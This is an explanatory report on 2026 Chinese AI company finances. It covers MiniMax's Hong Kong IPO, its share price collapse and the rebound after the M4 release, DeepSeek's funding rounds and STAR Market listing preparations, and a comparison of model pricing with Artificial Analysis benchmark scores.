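MiniMax, a Shanghai developer of AI models and consumer apps, listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, one day after Zhipu. Its share price reached eight times the offer price in March and then fell 93%, to HK$87.40 on 25 November. IPO investors who kept their shares until then had lost almost half their money, while Zhipu's still had large gains. In early December a new model, M4, lifted MiniMax's share price by almost 40% in two days.

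### Apps, models and customers

Yan Junjie, who had worked at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, founded MiniMax with colleagues in early 2022. The company grew through consumer apps. Talkie, known in China as Xingye, lets users chat with invented characters, and Hailuo AI makes short videos from written descriptions. More than 70% of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside China, according to its prospectus.

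MiniMax also sells API access to its models and publishes the weights of many of them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon already offer MiniMax models on their clouds, according to 虎嗅网's *腰斩的MiniMax，何时见底？* (2026). Moonshot has been negotiating with the same three companies over K3. In 2025, MiniMax's apps still brought in 362 million yuan, or 67% of its revenue, while the API and other business services brought in 177 million yuan.

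The consumer business has become less dependable. Its growth slowed from 181% in the first three quarters of 2025 to 82% in the fourth quarter. In late November 2026, Apple removed a MiniMax chat app from its store over "pornographic content", according to a headline shown with 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026).

### The January 2026 IPO

MiniMax sold its shares at HK$165 and raised $619 million for about 9.5% of the company. That price valued it at HK$51 billion ($6.5 billion), almost the same as Zhipu and just over 80 times its 2025 revenue. In its prospectus, MiniMax reported a net loss of $465 million on revenue of $30.5 million in 2024, and a loss of $512 million on revenue of $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025. Much of the loss came from the rising book value of preferred shares and used no cash.

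Members of the public applied for more than 1,000 times the shares set aside for them, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax破发！大模型价格战白热化 双雄回撤均超八成* (2026). 东方财富网's *MiniMax跌破发行价，盘中一度跌超7%* (2026) reports that the shares closed at HK$345 on the first day, up 109%. That gain went to the buyers rather than to MiniMax, which would have raised about $1.3 billion by selling the same shares at HK$345.

### Results for the first half of 2026

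MiniMax's revenue almost quadrupled in the first half of 2026, but its adjusted loss more than doubled. The table uses figures from 虎嗅网's *在座各位，谁还站MiniMax？* (2026). Some of the 2025 figures are calculated from the growth rates.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30 million | $117 million |
| Share of revenue from the API and business services | 30.3% | 63.4% |
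| Gross margin | 33.5% | 17.8% |
| Adjusted net loss | $139 million | $293 million |

The net loss before adjustments fell 11% to just over $350 million because the 2025 accounts included larger changes in the value of financial liabilities.

Gross profit rose only from about $10 million to $21 million, so each extra dollar of sales added about 12 cents to profit before research costs. Research alone cost $297 million. 虎嗅网 blames the falling margin on Token Plan, a cheap subscription that business customers use heavily, and on a price war among Chinese developers. Zhipu's gross margin also fell as its API sales grew, but only to 26.4%. Moonshot depends on API sales even more than MiniMax did in that half-year, though it charges much higher prices.

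MiniMax told analysts that its annual recurring revenue (ARR) had passed $800 million in August, when analysts had expected $600 million. It calculated the figure by multiplying one week's revenue by 52, so that week's revenue must have been about $15.4 million. Zhipu used a full month's revenue for its own figure. If a promotion had raised MiniMax's revenue that week to 20% above normal, its ARR based on a normal week would have been about $670 million.

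The shares rose 3.8% the next day, a small move for MiniMax. 羅尚沛, a director at Galaxy Securities, told the Hong Kong financial channel Now財經台 that the results were worse than expected and that MiniMax would struggle to gain an advantage over richer competitors.

### Share price and market capitalisation

MiniMax does not appear to have split its shares, so their price can be compared directly with the HK$165 offer price. Its market capitalisation implies it had about 309 million shares in January and 352 million in October. That 14% increase fits new share issues or staff awards better than a split, which would usually at least double the share count. Chinese newspapers also still quote the offer price and the March peak unadjusted.

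The table uses reported market capitalisations for the close on 9 January, March, August and October. The others are calculated from the share price and given as a range where the number of shares is uncertain.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Market capitalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January, offer price | HK$165 | HK$51 billion ($6.5 billion) |
| 9 January, close | HK$345 | HK$107 billion ($14 billion) |
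| March, highest price | HK$1,330 | HK$430 billion ($55 billion) |
| 8 June, close | HK$508 | HK$164–179 billion ($21–23 billion) |
| 10 July, midday | HK$260.80 | HK$84–92 billion ($11–12 billion) |
| 27 August, close | Not given | HK$110 billion ($14 billion) |
| 22 October, close | HK$160.70 | HK$57 billion ($7.3 billion) |
| 25 November, close | HK$87.40 | HK$31 billion ($4 billion) |
| 27 November, during trading | HK$111.20 | HK$39 billion ($5 billion) |
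| 4 December, highest price | HK$195.80 | HK$69 billion ($8.8 billion) |
| 4 December, close | About HK$155 | HK$55 billion ($7 billion) |

MiniMax's shares first closed below their offer price on 22 October, according to 财新网's *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司？* (2026). 每日经济新闻 reported a share price of HK$111.20 for 27 November, which was 33% below the offer price.

MiniMax was worth about 18 times its August ARR on the day after its results, five times on 25 November and about nine times on 4 December. At nine times its own August ARR, Moonshot would be worth $9 billion, even less than the $14 billion implied by Zhipu's multiple.

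### Why the shares fell

The decline began in March, as enthusiasm for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent program, cooled and DeepSeek cut the price of its V4 model. The decline sped up on 1 June, when MiniMax released M3. The shares opened higher that day but closed down 15.7%. M3 had 428 billion parameters, far fewer than its main Chinese competitors, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 overtook it within 12 days. MiniMax then halved M3's price, and the shares fell again.

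Investors were also expecting the lock-up to end in July. Only about 5% of MiniMax's shares could trade in the first six months, which made price moves larger, as with Zhipu. The July expiry freed another 46.44%, including shares that early investors had bought for far less than HK$165. The price had dropped more than 40% in the month before the expiry. On 10 July it fell another 12% by midday, to HK$260.80, according to now.com財經's *00100 MINIMAX-W 個股報價*. Investors had traded 8.7 million shares by then, more than half the number available before the lock-up ended.

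The one-year lock-up on Moonshot's existing shareholders would protect its share price from a similar wave of selling in the first six months but could lead to an even larger one later.

After the lock-up ended, mainland investors gained access to MiniMax through Stock Connect, which lets them buy Hong Kong shares. In the three trading days to 18 November, they bought HK$596 million more of its shares than they sold, but the price still fell 20.5%, according to a notice carried with 证券时报's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*.

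MiniMax released M3.1 Flash, its first new text model in more than four months, on 19 October. The model did not impress investors, according to 凤凰网's *MiniMax股价跌破IPO发行价，回吐自1月上市以来全部涨幅* (2026), which also attributes the fall in MiniMax's share price to high costs and price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic. But technology shares were falling worldwide at the time, so MiniMax's own problems explain only part of the October decline.

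The rebound on 27 November was also partly due to a promise by China's State Council, its cabinet, of more support for the capital markets. *Hong Kong AI Stocks Roar Back* (Faisal, 2026) reports both the promise and a 6.45% rise in Hong Kong's main technology index that day. MiniMax closed up 17% at HK$110.10.

### The Shanghai plan and the film studios' lawsuit

On 31 May MiniMax announced plans to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, but its shares fell the next day in the M3 sell-off. It is unclear how far the plan has progressed. As with Zhipu, the fall in the share price means the listing would dilute existing owners much more. To raise $1 billion, they would have given up about 4% of the company at the 8 June price, but about 20% at the 25 November price.

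MiniMax also faces a copyright lawsuit that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery filed in federal court in California in September 2025. The studios accuse it of copying their films and characters without permission and of letting Hailuo users generate videos of characters such as Darth Vader. The current state of the case is unclear.

American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes. If the studios won that maximum for 100 works, MiniMax would owe $15 million, about 5% of its adjusted loss for the first half of 2026. A court order restricting Hailuo in the United States could cost MiniMax more, because it earns most of its revenue abroad. Such an order would do less to stop people generating the videos, because MiniMax released the video model H3 with open weights at the end of July and users downloaded it more than 24 million times in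 three weeks. Moonshot is less exposed to such claims because it mainly sells text and programming models.

### The release of M4

MiniMax's shares started rising on the afternoon of 3 December, before the company released M4 that evening. *MiniMax飆19%帶動科技股，港股整體下跌* (李, 2026) reports that posts about early access to the model were circulating on X, and that the shares closed up 19.14% while the wider Hong Kong market fell. About half of the two-day gain therefore came before MiniMax had published any details.

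M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which it uses 66 billion for each token, and can take in a million tokens at once, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). It is more than six times the size of M3 and close in size to Moonshot's K3. In MiniMax's own tests, it led other Chinese open-weight models on most measures but trailed the best foreign closed models.

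On the morning of 4 December the shares rose almost 48%, and now.com財經's *【輪證泰度】MiniMax公布新模型M4 兩日飆逾六成* (2026) recorded a high of HK$195.80. The gain had shrunk to 27% by the midday break. The shares closed up just over 17%, according to 第一财经's *港股收盘丨恒指跌1.17% MINIMAX-W收涨超17%* (2026). That works out at about HK$155, about a fifth below the day's high and still 6% below the offer price.

Investors traded more than HK$14 billion of MiniMax shares that day. Even at the day's highest price, that is over 70 million shares, equal to a fifth of the company's stock, although many of them probably changed hands several times. Zhipu's shares also lost their morning gain and briefly fell below the previous day's close, even though Zhipu had released nothing.

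Some of the buying may have had little to do with M4's quality. Before the release, 李澤銘, investment director at Blue Water Capital, told Now財經台 that the shares had fallen so low that any good news would lead short sellers to take their profits. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, and when many buy back at once, they push the price up. 李澤銘 saw no clear improvement in the business.

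MiniMax's earlier releases also show that such reactions are hard to predict. The shares fell after M3 and M3.1 Flash but rose more than 13% on 31 July, when H3 came out. Moonshot could release a strong model just before its IPO and still get little increase in its share price.

### Why Chinese chips mattered to investors

American export rules limit which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy, and investors had worried that Chinese developers would run short of computing power. MiniMax adapted M4 to run on Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Alibaba's Zhenwu M890 chips. If MiniMax can serve customers cheaply on those chips, it can sell more API access without waiting for Nvidia hardware.

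The adaptation covers running the finished M4 model, but 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) points out that MiniMax did not train it on Chinese chips. The company may therefore still depend on foreign chips for its next model, and its share price could fall if it can't get them.

M4's design reduces the memory needed to serve each customer. While a model works through a long text, it stores data about every earlier token in a cache, which fills the chip's fast memory. M4 needs about a quarter as much cache per token as MiniMax's previous design. It also moves most of the cache to ordinary solid-state drives and keeps only the most frequently used parts in fast memory. For example, a chip with 60 gigabytes free can handle five conversations at once if each takes 12 gigabytes, but 20 if each takes 3, provided it can keep up with the calculations.

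In MiniMax's test, one Huawei chip produced 1,589 tokens a second, enough to serve about 16 users at 100 tokens a second per user. That was three times the output of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, although the Huawei chip has about half the memory and 13% of the computing power, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨MiniMax推新模型M4 算力約束下充分利用國產晶片*. The comparison changes both the model and the chip, so it doesn't show that Huawei's chip is better than Nvidia's. MiniMax also chose the test conditions.

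The result matters to Moonshot mainly because of M4's price. MiniMax charges customers abroad $0.80 per million tokens M4 reads and $3.10 per million it writes. The programming job that costs $7.50 on K3 would cost $1.91 on M4 if it used the same number of tokens. MiniMax also plans to publish M4's weights within weeks, once it and outside testers finish safety evaluations. Hosting firms could then offer the model too, shortly before Moonshot has to persuade investors that customers will keep paying K3's prices.

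## DeepSeek's funding and its preparations for a Shanghai listing

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou developer of open-weight models, took no outside money until 2026. It then raised about 150 billion yuan ($22 billion) in two rounds, including about 20 billion yuan from its founder. The second round reportedly valued it at 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) before the new investment, about 1.5 times Moonshot's $50 billion. DeepSeek is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, possibly in early 2027, when Moonshot hopes to list in Hong Kong.

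### From a hedge fund's project to outside investors

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had built that trades using computer models. Moonshot had to sell shares to investors from its first year, but DeepSeek did not. In a 2024 interview with a Chinese outlet, Liang said DeepSeek had no plans to raise money.

DeepSeek's lack of outside investors made it harder to keep staff. Employees had options to buy shares later at a fixed price, but nobody outside the company had ever valued those shares. Meanwhile, Zhipu's shares rose to 25 times their offer price. 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026) names three researchers who left. Luo Fuli went to the phone maker Xiaomi, Guo Daya to ByteDance for a package worth almost 100 million yuan ($15 million), and Wang Bingxuan to Tencent, which later became DeepSeek's largest outside investor.

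Computing costs were rising too. DeepSeek plans to add about one gigawatt of computing capacity, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026). American estimates put the cost of an AI data centre of that size, including chips, at tens of billions of dollars. Even if DeepSeek builds more cheaply in China, a hedge fund would struggle to pay for it alone.

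### The first outside round

DeepSeek began seeking investors in April 2026 and completed its first round in June. TechNode's *DeepSeek in talks to raise $7 billion* (2026), citing Reuters, gave a post-money valuation of 350 to 400 billion yuan, which China Money Network later converted to $52–59 billion.

The sums in the table come from Chinese press reports, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them. The stakes are calculated using a valuation of 351 billion yuan.

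| Investor | Reported investment | Stake this would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 billion yuan | See below |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 2.8% |
| CATL, a battery maker, and an affiliated fund | 5 billion yuan | 1.4% |
| NetEase, JD.com, IDG Capital and Monolith | 3 billion yuan each | 0.9% each |
| Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang | 1.5 billion yuan each | 0.4% each |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.98 billion yuan | 0.3% |

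The 351 billion yuan figure is unusually well supported for a private valuation. In July, three Shenzhen-listed companies disclosed indirect investments in DeepSeek. One of them, the luggage maker Korrun, had invested in a Monolith fund. According to Korrun's filing, the fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan ($52 billion).

第一财经's *DeepSeek真实估值浮出水面？* (2026) puts DeepSeek's valuation at 325 to 351 billion yuan. The lower figure is based on a filing by By-Health, a food supplement maker, which reported paying 130 million yuan for a 0.04% stake. But a stake rounded to 0.04% could be between 0.035% and 0.045%, which implies a valuation between 289 and 371 billion yuan. The filing is therefore no reason to prefer a figure below 351 billion yuan.

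It is unclear what Liang received for his 20 billion yuan. Before the round, he held 34% of DeepSeek directly, and a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en held 66%. 叶 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人* that these stakes fell to 31.01% and 60.19%. Both fell by the same proportion, so neither holder seems to have received any of the new shares. The new shares make up 8.8% of the company. At a valuation of 351 billion yuan, they are worth about 31 billion yuan, almost exactly what the other investors paid. Liang may have contributed the money without taking new shares, lent it, or not yet paid it in.

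Liang's direct stake was worth about $16 billion at the first round's price. In mid-July Bloomberg estimated his fortune at $36 billion. Some of that comes from High-Flyer, but Bloomberg probably also counts much of Ningbo Cheng'en's stake as his.

The investors accepted restrictive terms. All except the National AI Industry Investment Fund had to put their money into Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership that Liang manages, instead of buying DeepSeek shares directly. They got no votes in DeepSeek but received preferential access to financial information and priority in later funding rounds, according to 金融界. One investor who negotiated with DeepSeek told 第一财经 that he rated its technology among the best in the world but declined to invest because DeepSeek had not told him enough about how it would make money or how investors could eventually sell their stakes.

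### The second round

DeepSeek began preparing another round within weeks. The amount it sought grew quickly while the reported valuation stayed the same.

| Date in 2026 | Amount | Status | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | 50 billion yuan | Signing planned for late August | Caijing |
| Late August | 50 billion yuan | Near completion | Wall Street Journal; South China Morning Post |
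| 6 October | At least 80 billion yuan | Investors had signed term sheets for nearly 100 billion | Bloomberg |
| 22 October | About 100 billion yuan | Expected to close within days | Reuters |
| 22 October | $15 billion | Completed | Wall Street Journal |

A term sheet summarises the main terms of an investment and usually doesn't oblige either side to complete it. The two reports of 22 October give the same amount but differ on whether the deal was complete. China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) includes Reuters' warning that the terms could still change, while TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) summarises the Journal's report that the round had closed. A change in China's company register would be better evidence than either report. After the first round, the register showed the change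 on 14 July, about a month after the first reports that the deal was complete.

Tencent and CATL were again among the largest investors. 金融界's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026) lists several new ones, including Boyu Capital, CPE, state investors from the city of Hefei and a fund linked to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. It is not known how much each invested, or whether they too gave up their votes.

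Some of these investors may want more than a rise in the share price. Tencent could use DeepSeek's models in its own products, and chip companies could win a large customer. Such investors might accept a higher valuation than a pension fund would, so the price is weaker evidence of what DeepSeek would be worth on an exchange. CPE, Tencent, IDG Capital and reportedly the National AI Industry Investment Fund have also invested in Moonshot.

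### Why one deal can have several valuations

Both Caijing and the August reports described 500 billion yuan as the pre-money valuation. If DeepSeek then raised 100 billion yuan at that price, the calculation is:

- post-money valuation = 500 billion + 100 billion = 600 billion yuan, or about $90 billion
- new investors' stake = 100 billion ÷ 600 billion = one sixth, or 16.7%

Valuations of $75 billion and $90 billion for DeepSeek can therefore describe the same deal, before and after the new money. The August reports gave a third figure, $81 billion post-money, because DeepSeek was then seeking only 50 billion yuan. The yuan also rose slightly, so 500 billion yuan was worth $74 billion in August and $75 billion in October.

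The $90 billion figure depends on the pre-money valuation staying at 500 billion yuan while the round doubled in size. Radar Digital's *DeepSeek reportedly raised US$ 15 billion with Tencent and CATL* (2026) supports this, as it still gave about $75 billion before the new funds in October, but Radar Digital is a minor outlet summarising other reports. If the 500 billion yuan instead included the new money, the investors would own a fifth of DeepSeek.

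DeepSeek's share price rose 42% between the rounds, from the earlier round's post-money valuation of 351 billion yuan to the later round's pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan. If Moonshot's $50 billion valuation is also pre-money, the rise between its last two rounds was almost the same, at 43%.

The next table shows who owns DeepSeek. The last column assumes that all 100 billion yuan was spent on new shares at the pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan.

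| Shareholder | Before 2026's funding | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 66% | 60.2% | 50.2% |
| Liang, directly | 34% | 31.0% | 25.8% |
| Hangzhou Chengli | None | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | None | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| New shares from the second round | None | None | 16.7% |

Liang is generally understood to control Ningbo Cheng'en. If so, he would still control about three quarters of the votes through it and his own shares, even if every second-round investor could vote.

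### Revenue

Liang told investors that DeepSeek's ARR had reached $1 billion by late September, more than double its level a few months earlier, according to a report by The Information that China Daily summarised. Most of the income comes from API sales. Liang also said that DeepSeek had raised its prices without driving customers away.

DeepSeek's post-money valuation is about 90 times ARR, compared with 50 times for Moonshot, which reported the same ARR for August. In late November and early December, Zhipu and MiniMax were trading at only about 14 and nine times their August ARR. New cash explains part of the gap with Moonshot, since $15 billion of DeepSeek's $90 billion valuation is money investors had just put in. Excluding that cash, DeepSeek is still valued at 75 times ARR.

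The valuation has also not followed the stock market. DeepSeek was already seeking 500 billion yuan in July, when Zhipu was worth about $100 billion in Hong Kong. By mid-September Zhipu had lost more than half its value, but DeepSeek's investors still put in twice the original fundraising target. They may think DeepSeek is a much better company than its listed rivals. They may also have feared losing their only chance to invest before an IPO.

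Little else is known about DeepSeek's finances. Korrun's filing omits DeepSeek's assets, revenue and profit as trade secrets, according to 证券时报's *300577间接入股，DeepSeek最新估值曝光* (2026). It is not known whether DeepSeek makes a profit, how much it spends on computing or which period Liang used to calculate ARR. High-Flyer, the hedge fund it depended on in the past, may also have supplied chips, staff or office space at below-market cost. A prospectus would have to disclose any such dealings.

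DeepSeek reportedly plans to spend the money on more computing power, new models, and hiring and keeping staff. It is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia and designing its own chip for running finished models. It had about 300 employees in September and announced plans to hire 150 more. Liang hopes money from an IPO will also help pay for better incentives, according to an unnamed source cited by 金融界.

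### CITIC Securities and the tutoring stage

In July a person close to DeepSeek told 京报网 that the company had not decided whether to attempt a STAR Market listing at the end of the year (*DeepSeek估值超3500亿元*, 2026). By 9 September it had chosen CITIC Securities, one of China's largest investment banks, to prepare a listing. CITIC had begun due diligence, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026). The two had not yet signed a tutoring agreement, and DeepSeek had not set the size or date of the offering.

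Mainland IPOs require a tutoring stage that Hong Kong IPOs do not. The bank registers the agreement with the local office of the CSRC, trains the company's directors and main shareholders in securities law, and helps correct weaknesses in its accounting and management. This normally takes at least three months. The CSRC office then inspects the work before the company can apply to the exchange.

DeepSeek also needs to reorganise. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026) reports that DeepSeek planned to reorganise once the financing was complete, but gives no details. At a minimum, DeepSeek must convert from a limited company to a joint-stock company, as Moonshot did in July. It may also have to separate its business more clearly from High-Flyer's, because the STAR Market requires a company to operate independently of its controlling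 shareholder. But it does not have to unwind an offshore parent, the work that has delayed Moonshot.

### STAR Market admission rules

The STAR Market opened in 2019 and, unlike Shanghai's main board, accepts companies that have never made a profit. An applicant must have operated for at least three years, which DeepSeek had done by July 2026, and must meet one of five financial tests. Each test uses the market value the company expects at its IPO.

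| Test | Minimum market value | Revenue in the latest year | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion yuan | 100 million yuan, or no minimum after two profitable years | A profit in the latest year, or at least 50 million yuan over two profitable years |
| 2 | 1.5 billion yuan | 200 million yuan | Research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years |
| 3 | 2 billion yuan | 300 million yuan | Operating cash flow of at least 100 million yuan over three years |
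| 4 | 3 billion yuan | 300 million yuan | None |
| 5 | 4 billion yuan | No minimum | A large potential market, early results and a clear technical advantage |

The fourth test looks the easiest for DeepSeek. At its September run rate, it earns more than 300 million yuan ($44 million) in a single month. But if it applies before its 2026 accounts are ready, the latest full year will be 2025, for which its revenue is not public. The fifth test would then be an alternative. Regulators once used it almost entirely for drug developers but extended it to AI companies in 2025.

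If DeepSeek isn't profitable, it will join a separate tier of the STAR Market for loss-making companies. Individuals need at least 500,000 yuan ($74,000) in their accounts and two years' experience to trade on the market, and they must sign an extra risk warning before buying newly listed shares in that tier. Smaller savers can invest through funds. Foreign institutions can buy with a licence, or through Stock Connect once the shares qualify.

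The exchange also bars a share from rising or falling by more than 20% in a day after its first five trading days, so a jump like Zhipu's 42% on 22 June would have taken at least two days.

Lock-ups in Shanghai are longer than the one year that Moonshot's existing investors face. A controlling shareholder can't sell for three years after the IPO. Under a CSRC rule from 2021, anyone who bought new shares in the 12 months before the application must hold them for three years from the purchase. If DeepSeek applies before July 2027, both of its funding rounds fall within those 12 months, and its outside investors could not sell until the second half of 2029.

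A large company must normally sell at least 10% of its shares in a STAR Market IPO. At a valuation of 600 billion yuan before the offering, selling 10% would raise about 67 billion yuan ($10 billion), twice the highest figure reported for Moonshot's IPO. SMIC raised 53 billion yuan in its 2020 STAR Market IPO, which was long the market's largest. CITIC would have to invest up to 1 billion yuan of its own money in the offering and keep the shares for two years, which gives it some reason to resist an inflated price.

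### Why Shanghai might suit DeepSeek

DeepSeek has not explained why it chose Shanghai. As a mainland company, it could also issue H-shares in Hong Kong. Listing in Shanghai would let its investors, most of whom invested in yuan, sell their shares for yuan. DeepSeek would also not need the CSRC's separate clearance for an overseas listing.

DeepSeek has many state-backed investors, but they have put in fairly little so far. 叶 found five state-backed partners in the Monolith fund, from Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanghai and Suzhou, whose shares of the fund total about 600 million yuan. Together with the national AI fund's 980 million yuan, that is about 5% of the outside money in the first round. The state may have more influence than its shareholding implies, because Beijing has promoted the STAR Market as a source of capital for strategically important technology.

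DeepSeek may also get a higher price for its shares in Shanghai. Shares in Andon Health, a medical device maker that indirectly owns only 0.21% of DeepSeek, rose by almost 50% in five trading days around the July disclosures. This is a sign that some mainland investors are eager to own even a little of DeepSeek, though such enthusiasm can fade before an IPO. Companies linked to DeepSeek have already invested in the Shanghai market, buying 316 million yuan of shares in the 2026 IPOs of the memory chipmaker CXMT and the robot maker Unitree.

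### The timetable

In late August, sources for the Wall Street Journal and the South China Morning Post expected DeepSeek to apply as early as the end of 2026 and list in 2027. On 22 October the Journal reported a faster timetable, with a possible listing early in the new year.

That would require unusual speed. If DeepSeek signed its tutoring agreement at the end of October, when the second round was closing, three months of tutoring would end in late January 2027. In 2020, SMIC went from application to first trading day in less than seven weeks, but it already had shares in Hong Kong and years of published accounts. The chip designer Moore Threads, whose 2025 application also moved quickly, took a little over five months. DeepSeek would list in mid-March at SMIC's pace and in early July at Moore Threads' pace.

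DeepSeek could save time by having the exchange review a draft confidentially before it formally applies, an option Shanghai introduced for some technology companies in 2025. The listing would take longer if regulators asked many questions about High-Flyer or Liang's 20 billion yuan.

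## Valuations compared with the models' benchmark results

DeepSeek and Moonshot each put their annual recurring revenue at about $1 billion, yet investors valued DeepSeek at least one and a half times as highly. Better models don't explain the difference, since Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and DeepSeek's best model scored 32 on a widely quoted index of AI models' abilities in late October 2026.

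### The models on offer in October 2026

Kimi K3, which produced Moonshot's jump in sales, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, so the figure of about 50 billion given earlier was too low. The number of parameters used for each token largely determines how much computation that token needs.

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It is the same underlying model as K3 with further training through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. This training covered hundreds of areas of work, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. A "Highspeed" version runs two to three times as fast for twice the price. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November. By early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S.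 Model Level* (2026) was describing the model as open-weight.

DeepSeek's V4 series began on 24 April with V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token (Willison, *DeepSeek V4*, 2026). V4.1-Flash followed on 10 September. It scored higher than V4-Pro at about a quarter of the price per token (24/7 Wall St., *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model*, 2026). DeepSeek planned to send all V4-Pro requests to the cheaper model until a V4.1-Pro was ready (The Next Web, *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*), but later backed away from that plan, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), on the vendor blog Yotta Labs. An update on 17 October, V4.1-Flash-1017, improved the model's scores without changing its price.

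| Model | Release in 2026 | Parameters, total and active | Price per million tokens read and written | Licence or weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 17 July | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | $3 and $15 | Kimi K3 License |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | Same base as K3 | $2 and $10 | Weights promised by 4 November |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24 April | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion | $1.33 and $4 at peak hours | MIT |
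| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 10 September | 552 billion, 16 billion | $0.30 and $1.20 at peak hours | MIT |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 753 billion, about 40 billion | $1.40 and $4.40 | Weights available by October |
| MiniMax M3 | 1 June | 428 billion, active not given | Not given | Open weights |

The MIT licence lets any company sell access to DeepSeek's models without paying DeepSeek, but K3's licence requires most hosting firms to reach an agreement with Moonshot.

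If each model uses the same number of tokens, the programming job that costs $7.50 on K3 costs $5 on K3.1 Pro, $3.24 on GLM-5.3 and $0.72 on V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek halves its prices outside peak hours, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026). Moonshot and DeepSeek also give large discounts on text that a model has recently read, such as the same program files at each step of a long job. If 90% of the text read during the job qualified for the discount, the job would cost about $1.76 on K3.1 Pro and $0.19 on V4.1-Flash.

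Models don't all use the same number of tokens, however, so the cost of a finished task is a better comparison. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists an average of $2.11 per task in its index on its page *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Its page *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* lists $0.26, about an eighth as much. In July, K3 cost more than 20 times as much per task as V4-Pro, at $0.94 compared with $0.04 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

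Part of the change comes from DeepSeek's price rises. In August it raised V4-Pro's peak price from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens, according to *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI cut the price of one of its smaller models by about 80%.

Moonshot has lowered its prices since its last private funding round. A customer who moves from K3 to K3.1 Pro and uses the same number of tokens pays a third less. Such customers would have to use 50% more tokens to keep Moonshot's revenue from them level, and the company planned to double its ARR by December.

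### What the Intelligence Index measures

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index is a weighted average of nine tests, with knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each counting for a quarter. Most of the weight goes to tests in which a model uses software tools to complete a task instead of answering a question.

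The table shows the index and three of the tests in it. Artificial Analysis ran all of them.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | Zhipu GLM-5.3 | MiniMax M3 | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5 | 46 | 32 | 32 | 32 at most | 3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 67% | Not given | Not given | Not given | 11 points |
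| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) | 25.5% | 28% | 28% at most | 28% at most | 8 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | 34% | 13% | 13% at most | 13% at most | 8 to 11 points |

The upper limits are DeepSeek's scores, because no other model with published weights did better on those tests. The limits for M3 hold only if Artificial Analysis included it.

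The margins are estimates from the number of tasks in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. If a model completes a share *p* of *n* tasks, and those tasks are a random sample of similar work, then:

- margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so a score of 67% has a margin of about plus or minus 11 percentage points. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which reduces the effect of luck somewhat but doesn't add tasks. The margin for the whole index is a weighted combination of the margins for the separate tests, excluding AA-Briefcase because its scores aren't simple percentages. K3.1 Pro's 14-point lead over DeepSeek and Zhipu is much too large to be chance. DeepSeek's 2.5-point lead on FrontierCode amounts to about three tasks and could easily be chance.

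A few days earlier, K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on the previous version of the index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open-weight model, or model about to become one, had come so close to the best closed models. On version 5, Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind.

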